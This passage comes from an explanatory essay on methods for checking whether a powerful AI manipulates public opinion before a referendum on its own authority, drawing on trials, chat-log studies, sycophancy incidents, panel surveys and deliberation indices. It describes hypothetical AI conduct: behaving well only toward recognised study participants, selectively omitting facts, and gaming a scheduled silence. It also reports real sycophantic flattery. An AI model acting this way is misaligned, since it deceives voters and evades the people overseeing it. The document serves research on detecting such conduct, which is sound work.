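The AI would also influence the control group indirectly, through other people. If conversations with the AI raised support by 12 points, and friends and newspapers passed on half of that effect to the control group, the trial would measure a gap of only 6 points and need four times as many participants to detect it. Once the AI had influenced both groups equally, the gap would be zero however large the effect was, and a naive reader could conclude that the AI had no influence.

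The drafters could delay this by introducing the AI's services to one region a year, in random order. Regions still waiting would serve as controls for those that had started, until the last region joined. After that, the verifier could still vary particular features of the AI by lottery, such as by letting it discuss politics with some people and not others. The difference between the two groups would show the effect of those discussions, but not of anything the AI did to both groups, such as influencing the news.

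All these trials assume that the AI treats participants as it treats everyone else. If it could recognise participants, it could behave well towards them while manipulating the rest of the country.

### Testing the method as well as the shift

Even a large and certain shift would not show that the AI had broken its promise, because people may have changed their minds in response to good arguments, manipulative cues or both. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

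It would help to add a third group that reads a leaflet with the main facts on both sides, including the stopped benefits. Suppose average support is 50 among people who neither talk to the AI nor read anything, 55 among people who read the leaflet, and 62 among people who talk to the AI. Balanced information could account for 5 of the 12 points between the first group and the last. The other 7 might come from manipulation, or from the AI answering questions better than a leaflet can.

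The verifier could also randomise the suspected technique itself. An AI adviser might present the same facts about the referendum to 5,000 night-shift workers, a randomly chosen half at the end of a shift and the rest after a day off. If support were 4 points higher among the tired workers, the facts could not explain the difference. That would be good evidence that the timing worked by weakening people's judgement. The verifier would still have to show that the AI had used such timing on the public, and this kind of experiment can only test techniques the verifier already suspects.

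## Records of people using deployed AI systems

Usage records, the stored conversations between an AI and its users, cover people who came with their own problems and weren't thinking about research. The records are also numerous enough to reveal things that happen once in 10,000 conversations. An AI that behaved well only when it recognised an experiment could still leave evidence of its bad behaviour in these records.

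Records could also expose manipulation that no single conversation would show. Suppose the AI has wrongly stopped 9,000 people's benefits. When voters ask how well it has governed, it mentions this error to 60 per cent of its firm supporters but only 15 per cent of undecided voters. Each answer might look short and reasonable on its own, but thousands of them together would be good evidence that the AI was choosing its facts to suit the listener, even if no voter had complained.

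### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the first large study of this kind, examined the broader question of how often an AI might leave people less in charge of their own beliefs and choices. It covered about 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Of the four researchers, only Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

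They looked for three kinds of distortion:

- Reality distortion: the person comes to hold inaccurate beliefs.
- Value judgement distortion: the person's judgements of what is right or important stop reflecting their own values.
- Action distortion: what the person does, or what the AI does for them, conflicts with their values.

One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting the economy first, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

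Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. A good doctor has this potential because patients rely on her for facts and prescriptions, but she does not distort their choices. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written.

A small version of Claude first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger version, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. When it found moderate or severe potential, it also checked for signs of actual distortion. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of similar conversations, not the originals.

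Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Signs of actual distortion of beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and of actions in 0.018 per cent. Some of this actual distortion may have come from conversations with only moderate potential, so the figures do not show that most severe cases led to distortion.

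About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5 per cent on society and culture and under 1 per cent on software. Claude seldom invented facts. More often, it agreed too readily with users looking for confirmation, for instance by treating a technical glitch as proof that someone was spying on them.

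The nurse's conversation would probably have received a low rating, because she did not ask the AI for a moral verdict and everything it told her was true. A classifier without information about the stopped benefits could not have detected that the AI left them out.

### How far to trust the percentages

To validate the ratings, a human labeller rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for potential distortion and four for circumstances that might make it worse, such as emotional attachment to the AI. Claude's rating matched the human's exactly 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level unless the human chose "severe".

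If Claude had wrongly rated 1 in 100 of the 110,233 remaining conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, it would have produced about 1,100 false cases, almost as many as the roughly 1,140 cases that the study's 0.076 per cent represents. Fifty conversations are too few to rule out an error rate that low. The first filter also missed some cases, discarding about 12 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential in a separate test. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise estimates.

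### Why the study found no distorted values

Sharma and colleagues detected no actual distortion of value judgements, but they say this is not evidence that none occurred. Their method detects distortion only if users recognise the harm and say so in the same conversation. It would miss a user who realised a week later that she had adopted a view she did not really hold, since she might tell only a friend or no one at all.

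The definitions also made distorted values harder to find than distorted beliefs. The classifier could compare a belief with the facts, so a user who said he was now certain of a false conspiracy theory counted as a case of actual reality distortion, even if he was pleased. Most users in such cases continued to hold the false belief. Values can't be checked against facts in this way, so the classifier counted a changed value only if the user had taken it from the AI and later expressed regret or discomfort about that influence. This definition excludes anyone whose values an AI changed but who remained content.

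The distortion may in fact be rare. People who ask an AI "am I wrong?" may already have made up their minds and want support. Values may also be harder to shift in one conversation than beliefs about, say, a partner's motives.

Finding no cases is evidence against frequent value distortion that people notice and mention, but it reveals little about distortion they don't notice. Suppose that Claude distorted someone's values in 1 conversation in 10,000, or about 150 in the sample. If 10 per cent of those people had said so at the time, a perfect classifier would find 15 cases on average and would almost certainly find at least one. If only 1 per cent had said so, it would find 1.5 cases on average, and none about 22 per cent of the time.

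The classifier may also be able to find such cases elsewhere. The study used a second set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. It reports the ratings for conversations with actual value distortion, so the classifier apparently flagged some in that set.

### Why users approved

In that second set, users could give a conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The share was also above average for conversations with signs of actually distorted beliefs. It was much lower for those with signs of distorted values or actions, which is unsurprising because the classifier had often identified them by expressions of regret.

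One explanation is that people like being agreed with and don't notice the harm, as in the experiments on flattering AI advisers. Another, which Sharma and colleagues also raise, is that people may want to defer. A man who asks Claude to write a difficult message to his sister may know exactly what he is handing over and be glad not to do it himself. A verifier who treated every such case as a violation would override his choice in order to protect his autonomy.

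The comparison is also imperfect because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less compliant answer to the same question. People may also save their thumbs-down for failures such as code that doesn't run, which would lower the average rating for everything else. This can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern was consistent across subjects.

A verifier can't use thumbs-up ratings to distinguish people who knowingly deferred to the AI from people who failed to notice an influence they would object to, because both groups would approve.

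### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI relied on misleading user ratings when it updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release an overly flattering model. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The results of its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had no figures to set against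 the users' approval. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery, but OpenAI had no specific test for it before release. The company released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and watched early usage and feedback over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions.

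So within days, ordinary use exposed a fault that the trial had missed. Longer use may have helped expose it, since flattery can be pleasant at first but grating after many answers. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

This is encouraging for a verifier, but the fault was unusually easy to spot because it was crude and arrived all at once, and users remembered how ChatGPT had behaved the week before. An AI that became slightly more flattering every month for ten years would give them no such contrast. The case is also a reason to take an experienced tester's unease seriously even when the test results look good.

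### Evidence from outside the companies

Independent researchers can ask users directly for their records. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to chatbots. The team was mostly at universities, though OpenAI and Google gave it credits for using their models, and OpenAI also made a gift. The team could follow the same person through many conversations, often over months, which was not possible in the Claude study.

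More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages flattered or affirmed these users. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation lasted about twice as long on average. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have both talked longer and invited them. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of unharmed users, so the study can't show that flattery was more common in these conversations than in others, or that it caused the harm.

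Moore and colleagues also used an AI to label the messages, and its labels matched the human majority about 78 per cent of the time. They read every message flagged with the most sensitive labels, and confirmed only 82 of the 133 flagged as expressing violent thoughts. On this evidence, an AI can narrow down what people need to read, but its raw counts can be badly wrong.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) shows that a verifier would learn little by searching records for complaints. Potts and Sudhof examined 100,000 public conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Their AI classifier found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them, and in 79 per cent of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Many users had sent only one message and had little opportunity to object, but the share was still 50 per cent in longer conversations. These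 were mostly ordinary failures, such as confident wrong answers. Manipulation designed to escape notice would presumably provoke even fewer complaints.

### Gaps in the records

The Claude study examined each conversation separately, partly to protect privacy. In the nurse's case, a verifier would need to link her conversations to see that the AI kept raising the vote after night shifts. Outside researchers find it difficult to link conversations in this way. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot across conversations, but that data cannot be made public. When the researchers repeated the analysis on public conversations, they had to link them by scrambled internet addresses and rough location, and they advise caution about the results.

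Companies also decide which conversations to keep and who may see them. Sharma and colleagues used rated conversations to study changes over time because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. The agreement would need to go further and require someone other than the AI to store complete copies of its conversations from the first day. That would create a large archive of private conversations, so the drafters would also have to limit who could search it and for what purpose.

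The classifiers in these studies had an advantage that a verifier might lack. Potts and Sudhof trust their classifier partly because it is much more capable than the models whose conversations it judged. A classifier checking a superintelligent AI would probably be less capable than that AI.

Even complete and perfectly labelled records would not show what people would have believed without the AI. Someone who told Claude that his neighbours were spying on him might have become just as convinced on his own. It is also hard to tell whether the AI caused changes over time. Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose during 2025, most sharply around June. Sharma and colleagues could not determine whether this was because of new versions of Claude, users becoming more willing to confide in it, or different people leaving ratings. A verifier who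 found that the AI's political conversations had become more one-sided over ten years would have evidence about its conduct, but could not calculate from the transcripts how many of the 30 points it had gained that way.

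## Tracking preferences over time and after exposure ends

An ordinary poll draws a new sample each time, so ten years of polls could show that support for widening the AI's authority had risen from 40 to 70 per cent, but not who had changed their minds. A panel survey asks the same people the same questions at intervals, so a verifier could see which of them switched, when, and whether they later switched back. People also change their minds when nobody is manipulating them, so the verifier would first need to know how much opinions move without manipulation.

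### Ordinary drift

In the late 1950s, researchers interviewed the same Americans three times, about two years apart. The political scientist Philip Converse analysed their answers in a 1964 essay. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered at random. Their party loyalties were much more stable.

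Converse also found that a person's first answer predicted the third about as well as the second answer did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answer should have predicted the third better, because it was more recent. One question asked whether government or private business should take the lead in areas like housing and electric power. The answers fitted a model in which some people never changed their opinion and everyone else answered at random. Converse estimated that less than 20 per cent of the electorate had a real opinion on the matter. Other researchers blame vague survey questions for some of this instability.

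On these figures, about a third of voters might switch sides between two interviews without anyone having influenced them. But random answers push support towards 50 per cent, so they could not have raised it from 40 to 70 per cent.

### Separating lasting changes from passing ones

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned Converse's observation into a general test. They contrast two kinds of respondent. Someone with a settled disposition may give an unusual answer after a bad week, but she returns to her usual one. Someone who actively updates starts from her latest view and carries any change forward. With three interviews, the model predicts a person's third answer from the first two:

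E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the person's three answers, and E(y₃) is the expected value of the third. The constant α is the same for everyone. β measures consistency, and ranges from 0 if the earlier answers don't predict the third to nearly 1 if they predict it very well. φ divides the weight between the two earlier answers. If φ is 0.5, they count equally, as we would expect if people have settled dispositions. If φ is close to 1, the more recent answer gets nearly all the weight, which suggests that changes last.

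Suppose α is 10, β is 0.8, and a voter rates the proposal to widen the AI's authority at 30 out of 100 in the first interview and 70 in the second. If φ is 0.5, the model predicts a third rating of 10 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 50, halfway back to where she started. If φ is 1, it predicts 10 + 0.8 × 70 = 66, close to her second rating.

Kiley and Vaisey fitted the model to 183 items from the General Social Survey, a large American survey that interviewed three groups of people three times each between 2006 and 2014. Most estimates of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 items showed no evidence of updating. One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had settled views, about half of them, or 129, should have given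 the new answer again in the third interview. The actual number was 147, and the extra 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, are the evidence for lasting change.

The exceptions are more relevant to the referendum. All six questions about gay rights showed updating, in years when leading politicians were changing their own positions. The highest φ was for confidence in the leaders of the executive branch, at 0.95 in the group for whom the president changed between the first two interviews, but only 0.57 in a group interviewed entirely under Barack Obama. People made lasting changes to their answers when there was a new president to judge. Voters would also have something new to judge if hospital queues really had shortened, so a high φ would be consistent with honest government as well as manipulation.

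A low φ would not show that the AI had left opinions alone either, because the model does not detect changes that move everyone in the same direction. Suppose the AI added 10 points to everyone's support between interviews, so that a typical person went from 40 to 50 to 60. If opinions were otherwise settled, the model could fit this with α at 15, β at 1 and φ at 0.5, since 15 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 40 = 60. Everyone would appear to have a settled disposition despite having moved 20 points. The verifier would therefore also have to check average support, which would show the increase.

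Four years may also be too short to see how adults change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer panels that attitudes change after major life events. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* traces part of this disagreement to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much. A verifier would need to know how much, since a voter whose support for a candidate moves from 49 to 51 out of 100 matters more to the result than one whose support moves from 10 to 40.

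A panel can also show how much of a shift in opinion comes from people changing their minds and how much from new voters replacing old ones. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that many Americans changed their own views on gay marriage in this period, whereas views on legalising marijuana shifted mainly because younger people replaced older ones. In the referendum case, suppose 15 of every 100 voters died over the ten years and 15 young people replaced them. If 6 of those who died had supported the AI and all 15 newcomers did, support would rise by 9 points. The other 21 points would have to come from people who changed their minds.

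### Paying people to change what they watch

A withdrawal test reduces people's exposure to a suspected influence and checks whether their views return to what they were before the exposure. If support for the AI depends on what it keeps telling people, that support should fall when the messages stop.

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried something close to this with American television. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes how they recruited 763 regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News and offered a randomly chosen 40 per cent of them $15 an hour to watch its rival CNN instead. This group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week for four weeks in September 2020. The researchers paid only those who passed quizzes about the programmes, according to Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, and the viewers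 got 12.4 out of 15 questions right on average.

Broockman and Kalla surveyed everyone three days after the payments stopped. The paid viewers were more supportive of voting by mail than the others, and less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent ballots. They also rated their warmth towards Donald Trump about 3 points lower, though the researchers found no effect on how they voted. Two months later, most were watching Fox again and had almost completely returned to their old opinions.

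Broockman and Kalla think a partisan channel continually replenishes its viewers' beliefs, which would mean the old opinions returned because Fox resumed supplying them. But the experiment added CNN as well as reducing Fox, and the researchers do not assume that CNN is more objective. The new opinions may have faded because the effect of a month of CNN wore off, much as the effect of a single conversation with an AI mostly wore off within months in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials. To separate these explanations, researchers would need people who gave up Fox, watched nothing in its place, and stayed away after the month ended. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking website, notes that Broockman and Kalla never told the paid viewers to avoid Fox, so some may have recorded it to watch later.

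### Paying people to leave Facebook

Two large trials came closer to purely withdrawing an influence. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) started with 2,743 Facebook users and had a randomly chosen subset deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left became less politically polarised but knew less about the news. They reported greater well-being and continued to use Facebook less after the experiment ended.

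In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) report a much larger trial, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week. People who stayed off for six weeks took less part in politics, mainly because they did less online. The effects on polarisation, opinions of the candidates, belief in the election's legitimacy and turnout were all precisely estimated and close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have reduced support for Trump slightly, but the estimate didn't meet the researchers' preset threshold for significance.

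The second result is reassuring about what five extra weeks of Facebook did to the people who volunteered, but it is much weaker evidence about what Facebook had done to them over the previous ten years. If an influence has permanently changed someone's opinion, the opinion won't change back when the influence stops. People who left Facebook could also still hear from friends and newspapers that had stayed. The volunteers were also unusual, since only 52,821 of the 10.6 million invited users, or about 1 in 200, agreed to take part and deactivate their accounts.

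Meta, which owns both platforms, invited the participants, deactivated their accounts and supplied usage data. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. A verifier would need at least those terms from the AI, and preferably someone other than the AI would cut off participants' access to it.

These trials also measured whether people wanted the influence back, which opinion polls leave out. After four weeks without Facebook, people valued it less, so some of their earlier attachment may have come from habit. The Fox viewers mostly returned to watching Fox. A voter might return to the AI out of habit or because it gives good advice, but one who tried a month without it and didn't want it back would at least be judging from experience of both.

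### Four weeks with a chatbot

Long-run trials of chatbots have so far studied attachment more than politics. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), 981 people used a chatbot daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it and whether conversations were personal, impersonal or on any subject. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not randomise how much people used it, so loneliness may have led people to use it more.

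*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) reports trials with 3,532 people that randomised how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet showed growing signs of attachment and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health.

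A single satisfaction survey would have missed this gap between liking something and wanting more of it. A panel could look for the same gap in the referendum case. If the AI earned its support by governing well, people's satisfaction with its services should rise along with their support for widening its authority. If support kept climbing among people who were growing less satisfied, that would be a reason to suspect manipulation, although voters might also back the AI because they thought the alternatives were worse.

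### Power that leaves no grievance

Political theorists have also faced a version of this problem. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes criticised colleagues who looked for power only where people openly disagreed or where someone kept complaints off the political agenda. He argued that the most effective power may shape what people want, so that they accept their position and never form a grievance. In his view, treating the absence of complaints as real agreement rules out manipulated agreement by definition.

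Critics replied that nobody can observe such power. If the theory treats complaints as evidence of oppression and their absence as evidence of deeper oppression, nothing could count against it. A researcher who claims to know people's real interests better than they do may also be presenting her own politics as a finding. The same objections would apply to a verifier who concluded that most voters had been manipulated because they seemed too happy.

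Lukes suggested looking at how people behave in abnormal times, when the power over them weakens. John Gaventa did this in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of a valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. A London-based company owned most of the land and the coal beneath it. Many residents were poor, but for long periods they protested little. Gaventa examined why, and what people did when the company's power weakened or they gained outside allies. In the 1970s, residents formed community organisations and began to challenge the company. If they had been content all along, slightly more freedom should not have changed their behaviour much.

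This method makes the theory testable, because people might have stayed quiet when the pressure eased. But it leaves two other explanations open. The residents may have resented the company for years and kept silent because it could take away their homes and jobs. The political scientist James Scott later argued that powerless people often hide their complaints like this. Alternatively, the outside allies may have given the residents a new grievance, as CNN may have given Fox viewers new doubts about Trump.

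Collecting private answers before the pressure eases could help a verifier tell whether people stayed quiet out of fear or because the AI had shaped what they wanted. Suppose list experiments, which hide each person's answer, found complaints about the AI among 30 per cent of voters in year eight, although hardly anyone complained in public. A wave of open complaints in year nine would then look like people losing their fear. If the earlier experiments had found almost none, it would be more plausible that the AI had shaped what people wanted, and also that someone else had stirred them up.

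### Arranging a loosening

The agreement could schedule such a test instead of waiting for the AI's power to weaken by accident. For three months before the vote, the AI would stop talking about politics in a randomly chosen half of the country's towns, but would still run the hospitals there as usual. If support fell from 70 to 55 per cent in those towns and stayed at 70 in the others, half of the 30-point rise would depend on the AI continuing to talk about politics.

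A drop in support would not prove manipulation, because the effects of honest teaching fade too, and some voters may have forgotten accurate figures about hospital queues. Steady support would not rule out manipulation either, since its effects can last. But if support fell below half, the drafters would know that the result depended on who had talked to voters most recently. They could reasonably require a period of silence everywhere before the vote. A superintelligent AI that knew about this rule could concentrate on changes that would outlast the silence.

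### Opinions that should have moved

A verifier who looked only for sudden changes would also miss an AI that manipulated people to keep their opinions from changing. Suppose support reached 70 per cent in year six and stayed there while hospital queues doubled. Voters might have decided that the AI was still better than the alternatives, or the AI might have kept the news from them. The Fox experiment contains a mild example. According to Truth or Fiction, CNN devoted 21,244 words to Trump's failures to protect people from COVID-19, and Fox devoted 2,086. Fox viewers' good opinion of him may have been stable partly because they heard so little that could have changed it.

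The verifier would therefore learn more by comparing opinions with events than by counting how often opinions change. Converse's random answerers changed their answers constantly without learning anything, while someone who has thought hard about a question may keep the same view for life. The verifier could send a randomly chosen half of the panel a short, accurate account of the 9,000 people whose benefits the AI wrongly stopped. If support fell by 12 points among those who read it, many people had been supporting the AI without knowing a fact they considered important. If support did not fall, the readers might have already known about the error, thought it minor, or stopped listening to criticism of the AI, as people do with political parties even when no AI encourages them.

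### A panel that began before the AI

The most informative panel would interview people at least three times before the agreement began. The verifier would then know how much each person's opinions normally varied, and would have a record of their original views that didn't rely on memory. If the AI's services reached different regions in different years, the verifier could also compare when opinions changed. Suppose voters in one region moved towards the AI only after their hospital improved, while voters in another moved within weeks of getting an AI adviser, two years before their hospital improved. The second group's change would need an explanation other than better hospitals.

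The panel would have to keep its members, including those who disliked the AI. If it began with 400 supporters and 600 opponents, and 300 opponents left over ten years, support would rise from 40 to 57 per cent without anyone changing their mind. Answering the same questions repeatedly might also affect people's answers. Kiley and Vaisey point out that some respondents may form firmer views because of the survey, while others may repeat an old answer to seem consistent. A second group that joined later could help the verifier estimate these effects, but it would have no answers from before the AI arrived.

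Even a panel study with no dropouts would record changes in people's preferences but not how those changes came about. It might show the nurse as an opponent until year seven and a firm supporter from then on. A porter at the same hospital, who changed his mind after the AI's doctors treated his mother well, could have the same record.

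## Measures of deliberation and independent judgment

A panel can produce identical records for the nurse and the porter, so a verifier might also examine how well each reasons about the vote. Deliberative quality is how well people's judgments rest on reasons they have weighed themselves. Political scientists have measured it in parliaments and citizens' assemblies, mostly to find out whether people can discuss politics well. They did not design their measures to detect manipulation, and people can reason well from considerations someone else picked for them.

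### Scoring speeches

The Discourse Quality Index scores how people argue. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, based it on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's rules for fair discussion. A coder divides a debate into speeches, keeps the parts that propose what should or should not happen, and scores seven features:

- Participation: 0 if someone disrupts the speaker, 1 if not.
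- Level of justification: from 0 for no reason to 3 for at least two complete arguments.
- Content of justification: whether the speaker appeals to a group's interests, the common good or both.
- Respect for the groups that a policy would help: 0 to 2.
- Respect for other people's demands: 0 to 2.
- Respect for counterarguments: from 0 for ignoring them to 3 for acknowledging their value.
- Constructive politics: from 0 for holding to a fixed position to 2 for proposing a compromise on the question under debate.

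Researchers then add up the scores for the features that vary and tend to go together. Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on 56 speeches from a 1998 House of Commons debate on women's issues. Two coders, working separately, agreed on 91.5 per cent of 504 judgments, but on only 73 per cent of those about the level of justification. Both coders had helped design the index, so outsiders might agree less often.

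A score can be reliable without measuring whether speakers are sincere, which is what a verifier most wants to know. Habermas's rules include authenticity, meaning that speakers do not deceive others about their intentions. Steenbergen and colleagues left it out of their index because coders cannot observe what a speaker really wants. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) list sincerity and the substance of the arguments among the things the index does not capture. Bächtiger and Lindell also point out that researchers have not established thresholds for high and low quality, so it is unclear what counts as a good score.

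Suppose the AI told a public meeting what it told the nurse about hospital queues and the power supply. It could score well for giving complete arguments and appealing to the common good. Coders would not mark it down for leaving out the benefits that were wrongly stopped unless somebody else brought them up, because they score the treatment of counterarguments only when someone has raised one or the speaker anticipates it.

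Current AI systems already argue in a style that scores well on the index. Flechtner (2026) reports in *The Deliberative Deficit* that an automated version of the index gave discussions among AI agents an average of 2.94 out of 4, compared with 2.98 for human speakers at Europolis, a Europe-wide forum. If voters draft their letters and speeches with the AI's help, a verifier who scores public debate might mostly be measuring the quality of the AI's arguments.

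### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls measure what people think after they have had a good chance to consider a question. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and send them briefing materials that set out the competing arguments. The participants then meet, often for a weekend, to talk in small groups with trained moderators and put questions to experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards, they take the survey again. In the better designs, a control group answers both surveys without attending.

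In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters to discuss five issues, including immigration and health care. Compared with a control group, participants moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and felt less hostile towards the other party.

In the referendum case, a verifier could invite 500 randomly chosen voters to a weekend of this kind. If support for widening the AI's authority fell from 70 to 52 per cent among them and stayed at 70 in the control group, much of that support would have depended on people not having examined the question closely. That would not prove manipulation, since voters are often poorly informed even when nobody is trying to mislead them.

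Opinion change is a disputed measure of good deliberation. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) object in *How Deliberation Happens* that it can also come from group polarisation, in which like-minded people talk one another into more extreme views. The result also depends on the briefing materials. If the people who wrote them had never heard of the stopped benefits, participants might discuss the issue carefully for a weekend without learning about those benefits.

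### Whether preferences match considerations

The Deliberative Reason Index tests whether people who agree about the considerations relevant to a decision also agree about what to do. Two people who want opposite things can still score well together if they disagree about the considerations to the same degree.

Niemeyer and Veri (2022), in *Deliberative Reason Index*, set out the calculation. Participants rate a list of considerations, usually statements taken from public debate, and rank several policies. Here are invented answers from the nurse, the porter and a teacher, with 1 for the consideration they agree with most or the policy they like best:

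| | Nurse | Porter | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Considerations* | | | |
| Hospital queues are shorter | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| The power supply is reliable | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Human managers were slow | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The AI's mistakes can hurt people | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| People should keep the final say | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| *Policies* | | | |
| Widen the AI's authority | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Widen it for hospitals only | 2 | 1 | 3 |
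| Leave it as it is | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Narrow it | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The calculation begins by comparing each pair of people. A Spearman correlation, written ρ, measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for identical to −1 for exactly reversed. Each pair gets one correlation for considerations and one for policies. The distance between them, d, shows how far the pair is from perfect consistency:

d = |ρ(policies) − ρ(considerations)| ÷ √2

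| Pair | ρ, considerations | ρ, policies | Distance d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse and porter | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Nurse and teacher | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Porter and teacher | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0.35 |

The nurse and the teacher disagree about everything, but they are perfectly consistent. The porter shares most of the nurse's considerations but fewer of her policy preferences.

Each person's own score depends on D, the average distance in the pairs that include that person:

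individual score = (−2D + λ) ÷ λ

The constant λ is the largest average distance that the method treats as possible for a group of that size. Niemeyer and Veri give a value of 0.47 for three people, rising towards 0.71 for large groups. D is about 0.18 for the nurse and the teacher and 0.35 for the porter, so the nurse and the teacher each score 0.25 and the porter scores −0.5. The group's score is their average, 0. Niemeyer and Veri interpret 1 as perfect consistency, 0 as none, and −1 as preferences that go against people's shared considerations.

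Suppose that after a discussion the porter moves "widen the AI's authority" up to second and "leave it as it is" down to third. The distances in both pairs that include him fall to 0.07, and the group's score rises from 0 to 0.8, even though the teacher still opposes the other two on everything.

### Results and disputes

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index before and after 19 forums, using answers from 387 participants. The index rose in 16 of them, and taking part was associated with an average increase of about 0.11. Groups that began by working out their own rules for discussion tended to improve more. The evidence is limited because all the forums were in Western countries and only two studies had control groups, with 39 people in total. The index fell from 0.40 to 0.28 in one control group and rose from 0.43 to 0.45 in the other.

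Careless answers may not score about 0 on the Deliberative Reason Index. If two people answer at random, the correlations between their answers on considerations and on policies will usually both be close to zero, and the index will treat that similarity as consistency. *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (Veri, 2026) found that random answers in simulations scored an average of 0.39 in groups of 30 and 0.68 in groups of 100. The second figure is higher than most of the real forums scored after deliberating.

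Veri's correction gives less weight to cases where both correlations are below 0.2, which lowers the random scores to 0.13 and −0.09. The correction hardly changed the conclusions for five real forums. The exact figures may not apply to the published method, which compares pairs of people, because the simulations correlated answers across respondents. But a verifier should at least check how high a score chance alone could produce. Software by Umbelino and Veri, in *Methods for Deliberation Analysis*, does this by reshuffling the data, 10,000 times by default.

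Studies also use different versions of the formula, so comparing their scores requires care. Flechtner's version effectively sets λ to 0.71 for groups of any size, which would raise the three hospital-queue voters' first score from 0 to 0.33.

### AI inside deliberation

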